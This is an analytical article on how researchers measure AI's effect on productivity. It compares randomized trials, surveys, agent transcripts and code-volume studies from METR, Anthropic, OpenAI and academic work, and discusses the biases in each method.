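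Even with blind grading, a study needs a control group to measure how much time AI saves. In *Dr. Claw* (2026), seven doctoral researchers in AI tested a workspace for planning studies, running experiments and writing papers. Blind raters scored the work, but the researchers reported their times without AI from memory. Such reports are a poor substitute for a control group, since METR's developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, even though they had just finished their tasks.

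### Other designs

METR is considering several changes to its method. The simplest is to give everyone the same fixed task, so people can't withhold the work that AI does best. One such experiment recruited programmers through the freelance site Upwork to write a basic web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster (confidence interval 21% to 89%). Fixed tasks also make blind grading easy, because all the answers address the same question.

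The measured gain depends on the task researchers choose. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic web server is unlike most programming work, probably resembles many examples in the AI's training data, and came with automatic tests that the programmers could see. Researchers who picked an obscure part of a large, old project would probably have found a much smaller gain. An experiment with a fixed task can cleanly measure the gain on that task, but we would need a representative set of tasks to learn about a whole job.

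Another option is to randomize people, giving each person either AI for everything or no AI at all. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes one such trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, where AI raised productivity by 26% on average. Junior developers accounted for most of the gain. Value uplift is defined by comparing groups that can each choose their own tasks, as they can in this kind of trial. To measure it, researchers must also value what each group produces, but this trial counted output such as pull requests.

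Randomizing people instead of tasks also requires many more participants. Some people are much faster than others, and METR's first design avoided most of that variation by comparing tasks done by the same developer. With 16 people split into two groups, one unusually fast developer could determine the result. Anthropic had 960 researchers, and its estimate for papers still had a wide interval. METR also expects more people to refuse, because someone who won't do half their work without AI is even less likely to give it up entirely. Anthropic avoided refusals by letting the control group use whatever tools they liked, but this narrowed the difference in AI use between the groups. Among the social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

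Short, intensive trials may be the most practical way to keep a control group that works without AI. People who would refuse to give up AI for months might agree to do so for a few days at high pay, and researchers could watch participants closely enough to record how those with AI divide their time among several agents. If even short trials become too hard to run, researchers can compare people using a new model with people using the previous one, although this measures only the latest improvement. Other experiments vary how much people direct the AI, which helps more with dividing credit between people and AI than with measuring speed.

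A few days is too short to observe effects that build up slowly. The social scientists' extra projects may take years to yield results, and heavy use of AI may also change what people learn. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found in a randomized trial with 52 developers that AI help lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it for explanations instead of having it do the work. A short trial would measure any time the developers saved, but not how much their weaker understanding hindered them on the next task.

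## Surveys of researchers and engineers

Surveys do not require people to work without AI, because respondents only have to imagine doing so. They are cheap, reach hundreds of people in many kinds of job, and can include direct questions about the value of work, which METR's trials did not measure. But they rely on people's estimates of what they would have done without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

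### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. Half of them regularly used Claude Code. One question was about speed, meaning how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. Three others were about value, defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable":

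- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team replaced you with people "just like you (same skills, same knowledge)" but without AI, how many would it have to hire?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

The median answer for speed was 3x, while the medians for the three value questions were between 1.4x and 2x. Speed estimates should be higher than value estimates if people answer with their new tasks in mind, and METR had expected an even larger gap.

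METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR points out that 1.3x is close to the gain developers in its first trial thought they were getting. Those developers were wrong, so the similarity is not evidence that the survey's figure is right, although the survey's respondents may have gained more than the developers did.

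### Checking the answers

METR meant the answers to the questions about months and fractions to match. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to equal last month's work should have produced about half as much in one month without it. The answers differed noticeably, which diminishing returns could partly explain. METR also expected the question about replacements to get the highest answers, because several people sharing one job lose time coordinating, but it saw no clear sign of this. Respondents may have had a general impression that AI helped a lot and turned it into a number without working through each question.

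Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated. METR removed ten of the original 359 respondents because their answers had many signs of poor quality. Only about a third of respondents had no such signs. By far the most common problem was shares of working time that added up to at least 150%. The 3x median for speed can change with the strictness of the filter, but most of the other main results are robust to it.

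Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions, and METR looked at each case in detail. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions of what AI agents could do didn't match its own experience. Another did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity, not in value. It had too little information to judge the last two. METR calls these checks ad hoc. Seven extreme answers out of 349 hardly affect a median, so the typical answer could still be about right.

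Selection bias is a bigger concern. METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's professional networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. It paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire about it.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trials, which may have made their estimates more realistic or led them to overcorrect. AI may also help less with the kind of work they do. METR leans weakly toward the view that its employees were more realistic, in which case the other respondents' estimates are probably too high.

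As another check, METR asked people how much of their salary they would give up to keep their AI tools for one month. The median answer was 29%. If workers earned exactly what their work was worth, this would be a fair trade for someone who produced 71% as much without AI, which is a value uplift of 1.4.

METR considers this weak evidence. Employers get most of the benefit when an employee produces more, so employees' own willingness to pay may be a poor measure of the tools' value. METR had no salary data, so it used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate each person's pay from their employer and location. Answers varied enormously, and some people offered more than their entire estimated salary. For a future survey, METR suggests questioning employers instead, actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, and asking about other useful tools, since people might give up just as much to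 keep the internet.

### Anthropic's poll of its research staff

Anthropic got a higher figure when it polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI models. The estimate covered "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless".

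That wording doesn't hold constant the tasks within a project, and AI may lead people to run more analyses or write more documentation than they otherwise would. It also leaves "output" undefined, so one respondent may have been thinking of code and another of findings. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the figure's meaning is unclear. One straightforward reading is that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour.

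A fourfold gain on an unchanged mix of tasks is a demanding claim, because it means that what used to be a 40-hour week of work now takes ten hours. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the tasks it doesn't speed up, such as meetings, reading and deciding what to try next, could have taken no more than ten hours of the old week. METR suggests comparing survey answers with how respondents divide their time, but has not yet done this with its own data.

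Anthropic finds the poll result plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the details of the question, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The respondents were also judging their own employer's product.

Another survey at the company suggests that people may change their answers when they think a question through. In the Mythos Preview system card, a report published with the model, Anthropic describes asking 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, because that had happened with its previous model.

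### Hours saved by scientists

Surveys can also estimate how many hours AI saves. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom as part of a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. According to Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), about three quarters said AI saved them time, with an average saving of 6.9 hours a week. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that this average includes only the scientists who reported a net saving. If the rest saved nothing, the average across all respondents was about 5.2 hours.

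We can compare the surveys by asking how long people with AI would need to do what once took them a 40-hour week, assuming that each reported gain applies to the old mix of work:

| Survey | Reported gain | Hours needed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, output | 4x | 10 |
| METR, speed | 3x | 13 |
| METR, value | 1.4x to 2x | 20 to 29 |
| Codreanu and colleagues, scientists who saved time | 6.9 hours | 33 |

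The scientists' saving corresponds to a gain of about 1.2x. Much of the difference is probably real, since many scientists spend less of their time on code than Anthropic's researchers do. Sina reports that scientists in many fields spend nearly eight hours a week on physical experiments and data collection, more than they spend on data analysis. The form of the question may also matter, since people would more readily say that AI makes them three times as fast than that it saves them 27 hours out of 40.

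The scientists are not a representative sample either. Hall (2026) notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that they came from online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day.

### From hours saved to research gained

Saved time adds to research only if scientists spend it on research. The Korean workers in Suh and Oh's survey took most of their saved time as leisure, but the scientists said they put most of theirs back into work. According to Sina, they spent nearly 30% of their saved time producing more research, about 20% on experiments and data collection, and about 20% on harder problems.

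Scientists also spend some of the saved time checking what the AI produced. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of that time on checks, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the 6.9 hours saved don't already exclude checking, someone who spends a quarter of them on checks has about five hours left.

The remaining hours may not help at the stage of research that is holding up the rest. About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Sina gives the example of a research group that used to come up with ten promising ideas a month and could test eight of them. With AI, the group has 100 ideas a month but can test only ten, so it gets only 25% more results from ten times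 as many ideas.

The value of those results depends on which ideas the group tests. If it can tell in advance which of the 100 are best, it may learn far more from its ten tests than it did from the old eight. If the AI's ideas are worse than its own and it can't tell them apart, the extra tests may add nothing. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey had not looked at the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, but suspected that many were worth considering.

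The scientists gave mixed accounts of how AI affects their choice of problems. More than 60% said it had broadened research or made it more ambitious, but nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work. A scientist who saves seven hours a week and publishes more papers could still produce less of value if their projects became less important.

More than 80% of the scientists thought their own or their laboratory's output had risen over the past three years, but that comparison also includes the effects of new staff, funding and equipment.

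Questions about future discoveries are even further from a measurement. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of academic scientists who use ChatGPT, reports that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The 250 respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and said whether AI would bring it sooner (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). Their answers show optimism among people who already use AI, but not whether AI has sped up any research so far.

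### Whom to ask

METR notes that surveys have tended to find larger gains than experiments. Timing may explain part of the difference, because most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when AI was much better. As far as METR knows, only its own first trial compared perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. We can't simply subtract the gap it found, about 40 percentage points, from every later survey's estimate, because the developers in the trial used older tools and their tasks stayed much the same with AI.

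Surveys may be better at tracking change than at measuring the size of the gain. If people overestimate by a similar factor each year, the trend in their answers will still be roughly right. METR wants to survey the same participants again, which would also let it compare their forecasts for 2027 with what they report that year. But the amount they overestimate by may change, for example if people forget how long their work took before AI.

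METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they survey managers or staff who study productivity. It considers these people closer to being experts, because they deal with decisions about spending on AI tools, and expects their answers to be less biased. A manager can also compare several employees and see which of their work the team uses, while an employee has only their own memory of working without AI to compare with.

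Managers have biases too. A manager who approved a large AI budget has a reason to believe it paid off, and one who tracks the team's work by counting pull requests may mistake more activity for more value. The 48 founders and managers in METR's survey answered about their own work, so their answers can't show whether managers would give lower estimates for their staff than the staff give for themselves.

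## Usage logs and transcripts of AI agents

Each session with a coding agent leaves a transcript that shows what the person asked for, what the agent did and when. Researchers can analyze thousands of transcripts without asking anyone to give up AI or to remember how they used to work. METR explored transcripts as an alternative to its randomized trials, which its *Progress Report* (2026) calls unreliable because developers now withhold tasks and run several agents at once. But transcripts cover only work done with AI, so researchers still have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. Most use another AI model to make that estimate.

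The calculation usually has four steps:

1. Classify each session by the kind of task it involved.
2. Have a model read the session and estimate how long a skilled person would have needed without AI.
3. Subtract the time the person spent with AI to get the time saved, or divide by it to get the task speedup.
4. Weight each kind of task by its share of people's work, and add up the gains.

### An estimate for the whole economy

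Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used this method at Anthropic to estimate how much the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy. As METR explains, they matched conversations to O*NET, a US catalog of occupations and the tasks that make up each one. People regularly used Claude for about 11% of these tasks, weighted by wages. A model's estimates of the time needed with and without Claude suggested that it cut the time for a task by 80%, a fivefold speedup. The gain in output is then:

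0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.18

This is close to the published figure of roughly 17%. The logarithm comes from an assumption about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Tamkin and McCrory set it at 1, so people keep spending the same share of their time on each kind of task however fast it becomes. METR's engineer also kept the same split of time. Half of the day's work became twice as fast, so value rose by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. Here 11% of the work becomes five times as fast, so value rises by a factor of 5^0.11, or 1.19, an increase that the logarithm slightly underestimates.

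If people needed every kind of work in fixed proportions, the elasticity would be zero. The 11% would shrink to 2.2% of the old working day, so the whole day's work would take 91.2% as long, a gain of about 10%. METR notes that Appel and colleagues (2026) have since calculated bounds for different elasticities, but they too assume the same speedup for everything within an O*NET task.

METR objects mainly to that assumption, because the 11% comes from the tasks people did before AI, while the fivefold speedup comes from the requests they now choose to give Claude. One O*NET task for secretaries covers invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements. Suppose a secretary used to spend an hour a day on this task: six minutes on memos that summarize a source, which Claude makes five times faster to write, and 54 minutes on documents that Claude can't help with. The secretary now writes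 many more summaries and still spends an hour a day on the task.

The logs contain only the summaries, so the calculation treats the whole hour of old work as if it now took 12 minutes, when it would actually take 55. If every category were like this one, AI would speed up the old mix of work by less than 1%. METR doesn't estimate how far people have shifted within categories, but it thinks the shift is probably large enough to make 17% an overestimate. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledged a related bias, that people tend to use Claude for the tasks it speeds up most.

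### METR's transcript study

METR tried the method on its own staff in February 2026, analyzing 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical employees had produced in January. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to shorten the transcripts while keeping the code changes. It then used GPT-5 to judge which requests had succeeded and to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same results.

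The instructions to GPT-5 excluded work that would not exist without AI. Setting up agents counted as zero minutes, as did failed or abandoned requests. If an agent built a feature, found a bug in its own code and fixed it, only the feature counted.

To measure time spent with AI, METR divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each window once, even if the person was using several agents. This method handles parallel work better than METR's trials did, but it misses time that people spend reading an agent's code without typing anything.

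| Employee | Main agents running at once | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Time saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Allowing for day-to-day variation, METR puts the time-saving factor between about 1.5 and 13. It considers this a soft upper bound on how much more productive each person became, and employee A's figures show why. Multiplying A's hours by the factor gives about 130 hours of an engineer's work per day, or more than a year and a half of full-time work over A's 26 active days in one month. A's highest-scoring session, with a factor of 196, took two messages. The agent compared 23 software tools against a specification, which GPT-5 estimated would take a person 13 hours. It is hard to know whether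 anyone would have spent that long on it, and such Cadillac tasks raise the factor much more than they raise the value of the work.

METR checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 made by its staff. GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. They were usually too high, partly because GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful when someone ended a session without complaining. It also assessed each transcript separately, so it could count a task that failed in one session and succeeded in the next as two successes. The staff's figures were also estimates, so nobody has checked the method against measured times.

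METR also asked several staff members at the end of the day how much Claude Code had sped up their work that day. All the answers were lower than the speedup calculated from their transcripts. Since people in METR's first trial overestimated their own speedup, this suggests that the transcript method overestimates it even more.

The factor also applies only to time spent with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings at a factor of 1, for an overall factor of 2.5. This overall factor is still new-task uplift. If the researcher's day before AI was also half coding and half meetings, the same work would now take five hours instead of eight, for a factor of 1.6.

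People who ran more agents at once had higher factors. METR suspects its trials may have understated what AI can do, because developers were supposed to complete one task at a time. But the extra tasks people fit in by running agents in parallel may be the ones they value least.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the human effort behind the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It took the median of several noisy model estimates and sorted the results into broad groups. Like METR, it treats the implied gain as an upper bound.

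### Agent runtime at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two sets of figures on its own research organization, *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration* (November 2026). Both begin with figures on how much its researchers use agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) report the November figures.

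| | September report (mid-August) | November report (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per day |
| Median researcher's daily use, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile of daily use | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The 3.1 figure measures agent runtime, which is an input, although Fortune (2026) reported it as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked. Runtime includes time that agents spend on failed attempts, repeating work and checking whether a training run has finished. METR's employee A sometimes ran agents in a loop that repeatedly fed them the same instructions, which could add hours of runtime without any real work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much runtime produces 3.1 times as much science.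 In clock time, 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work.

Spending on AI is also an input, and it has grown quickly. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, by Emberson for Epoch AI, analyzes the same data. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said the increase could reflect more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and the software around them work. At $2,400 a day, a researcher working 250 days a year would use $600,000 of AI. OpenAI presumably pays less than the list price to run its own models, but the cost is large enough to matter for any estimate of research per dollar.

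Other counts grew at very different rates. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, read OpenAI's November charts as showing an eightfold rise in lines of code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. In September, OpenAI had reported that experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown a lot over that period. Agents can write code for any number of experiments, but running each one takes computing power.

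Evidence from outside the logs is a better sign that agents replace some human work. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which those requests moved. This suggests that agents now answer questions that once took both a researcher's and a colleague's time, although OpenAI has not estimated how many hours that saves.

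### How often agents succeed

OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, EconoTimes reports that the share completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs finished models for users.

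To turn a success rate into time saved, we need to know how long people spend instructing the agent and checking its work. Suppose a researcher has ten three-hour tasks, spends half an hour on each to instruct and check an agent, and does the failed ones by hand. At March's success rate of 23%, the ten tasks take 28 hours instead of 30, a productivity gain of 7%. At October's 46%, they take 21 hours, a gain of about 40%. If instructing and checking took an hour and a half per task, delegating would lose time even at the October rate.

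As researchers learn what agents are good at, they also change the mix of tasks they delegate. Suppose they gave agents only monitoring and serving code, with fixed success rates of 79% and 25%. If monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. People who trust agents more may also give them harder work, which would bias the success rate downward. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that its figures don't separate better agents from changes in what researchers delegate.

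The success rates in the September report also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 30 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear. The reported success rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The omitted tasks are probably not typical either. It is much harder to tell whether an agent interpreted an experiment correctly than whether it fixed a crash, so the rates may mostly describe work with a clear right answer.

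OpenAI's September rates came from an AI model that reviewed the sessions, so they also depend on that model's mistakes. If the model recognized 95% of real successes but also accepted 20% of failures, a true success rate of 30% would be reported as 42.5%. Such errors may grow as agents get better at producing work that looks right, and a judge similar to the agent may miss the same flaws. Task lengths are also estimates, and if OpenAI's are off by as much as METR's were, many tasks in the two-to-four-hour group belong in another group. OpenAI also updated its method for the November comparison, so the November rates can't simply be added to the September series.

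Agents often needed help even on tasks that succeeded. In the September data, which covered the previous six months, a person corrected or redirected the agent at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This measure counts a one-line reminder the same as an hour of rewriting. Liao and colleagues found something similar in over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. The academics asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task required more scientific expertise.

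Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these records show agents to be far less capable than benchmarks suggest. A common benchmark measure is how long a task would take a human, for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths predicted from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark problems, but part of the gap may come from counting only unaided success. A researcher may step in to save time or change the plan on a task that the agent would eventually have finished.

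Anthropic's measure covers all of its AI research and development, not just the tasks people delegate. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so a hundred small fixes don't outweigh a month-long project.

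Anthropic's total includes work that nobody gives to Claude, so delegating more easy tasks can't raise the result just by changing which tasks count. Unlike Anthropic's figure, OpenAI's measure shows how often delegation fails. Both companies rely partly on their own models' ratings. If the weights are the hours people would need and supervision took no time, the work Claude leads would free 26% of those hours. That would speed up the old mix of tasks by at most 35%, not counting any speedup Claude brings to the other 74%.

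### Which parts of research agents do

O*NET covers the whole economy, so its categories are too broad to show which parts of AI research have changed. Epoch AI developed a similar classification for AI research and development, which OpenAI used to sort its agents' output. It has six phases:

- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
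- Build code and datasets.
- Run training, evaluations, hardware and the systems that serve models.
- Analyze experiments, models, deployment and outside work.
- Communicate findings, feedback, status and decisions.

OpenAI measured each category in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January 2026. Every category had grown by August, especially technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the tokens agents produced.

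That finding fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But tokens measure the volume of text, and a decision takes very little text. An agent could persuade a researcher to drop a project with one paragraph, while the project's code might run to thousands of lines. Planning would therefore be a small share of tokens even if agents had a lot of influence over it.

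Counting requests, by contrast, shows that academics use AI to help choose problems. Liao and colleagues found that academics exploring research directions often ask ChatGPT what to investigate. Once they are working on a specific question, they usually supply the idea themselves and ask the model to refine or evaluate it. Requests for ideas were a minority here too, since reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average academic's scientific messages.

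OpenAI's researchers also gave mixed accounts in interviews for the November report. According to The Rundown AI, they criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop" (careless machine-made work). They credited people with the ideas OpenAI had sampled from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that researchers would keep their advantage in ideas.

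OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep using frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, according to EconoTimes, 30% of its computing power. If output is proportional to headcount, a team that is indifferent between losing 40% of its people and losing the agents thinks that 60% of its people with agents would produce as much as all of them without, which is a value uplift of about 1.7. The true figure would be lower if the team could choose to lose its least productive members, or if a smaller team wasted less time on coordination. The question was hypothetical, and the answers are as open to bias as those in METR's survey, but they imply a gain far smaller than the eightfold rise in code.

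## Counts of code and the quality of software

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Both figures are based on line counts and don't adjust for the value of the code.

### What Anthropic counts

Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when it could work alone for longer. Anthropic gives the baseline for its eightfold figure as 2024 in one passage and as 2021 to 2025 in another. If the second is right, output has risen more than eightfold since 2024, because the baseline includes some of the growth in 2025. Hiring more prolific programmers doesn't seem to explain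 the rise. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

The 80% is the share of lines merged into production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It leaves out scripts and experimental code. The company's leaders count those too, and put the share at 90% or more. Anthropic considers 80% conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's work and because other software generated some of the remaining lines. A rough calculation supports this. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work, so they are unlikely to be writing 60% more code themselves than they did in 2024.

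Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The company also says that it doesn't reward people for lines of code, so they have no reason to pad their work. But AI may still use more code than a person would for the same task, so Kwa has to assume that each line is as good and as concise as before when calculating what the eightfold rise implies for research.

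The company also says that Claude's code is good, meaning that it works and that other engineers can build on it. As evidence that the code works, the company reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges success by whether the agent clearly finished the job without needing corrections, so faults that appear weeks later don't count. The evidence on whether others can build on the code is staff opinion. In late 2025, many employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues', and by June 2026 many thought it was about equal, though not everyone agreed.

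### The share of code that AI writes

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn, Ryan Greenblatt's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published by Redwood Research, estimated that AI was writing nearer 50% of the code merged at Anthropic. That share has since passed 80%, but Greenblatt's main argument still applies. AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value, which raises AI's share of code much more than it raises useful output.

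Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day by hand, each worth one unit. An 80% share for AI is compatible with very different gains:

| | Lines by hand | Lines by AI | AI's share | Value of the day's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| AI replaces typing, and checking takes up the time saved | 20 | 80 | 80% | 100 |
| AI adds lines worth a tenth as much | 100 | 400 | 80% | 140 |
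| AI adds lines worth just as much | 100 | 400 | 80% | 500 |

Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. One reader expected at least a fourfold gain and objected that Greenblatt's guess could only be true if the quality of merged code had fallen a lot. But well-written code can still be worth little if the task is a luxury, such as a neat web page for viewing the results of one experiment.

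Data from outside Anthropic also show AI writing a large share of code but raising output only slightly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in over 30 million code changes by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised the quarterly number of code contributions by 3.6%.

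### A company that doubled its pull requests

Pull requests are a somewhat better unit than lines, because wordy code doesn't raise the count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

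To estimate AI's contribution, they compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between people and of anything that affected everyone at once, such as the target itself. Adopting AI and using it as much as the average user did in April 2026 raised output about 1.5 times. The quarter of users who relied on AI most gained about twice as much, though they may have used it more because they were already productive. The rest of the increase reached all developers together in early 2026, and it is unclear from the data whether better AI caused it. The effect of AI was therefore between 1.5 and 2.09 times, assuming the developers who adopted AI would otherwise have followed the same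 trend as their colleagues.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a public target. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The age of the code mattered more. Adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers who worked on large, mature projects.

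### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output from lines of code through to published releases. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and dated each developer's first use of AI using Microsoft's records and traces in public code, such as the configuration files that Claude Code reads. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with current developers would have been less reliable, because many who seem not to use AI may use it privately.

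The study covers three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, they had raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 36%, 109% and 34%. Demirer and colleagues add these effects together to get a total of about 180%, although the estimates come from different groups of developers. The same sums for other measures give:

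| Measure | Output with all three kinds of tool, relative to none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

People may adopt a new tool just as they enter a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis for two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and the packaging tool Docker raised them by 23%, far less than the agents did.

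Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of:

(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight on the earlier stage's output, and the exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, from which the formula predicts 54% more files. Applying the formula four more times, once for each later stage, gives 9% more releases. The measured increases were 51% for files and 10% for releases.

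In this model, unlimited code (an infinite A) would raise releases by only 9.5%, hardly more than autocomplete does. Agents working alongside developers raised releases by 20%, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The model is a simplification, with two parameters fitted to five numbers, but it shows how a very large increase in code can have a small effect on finished software.

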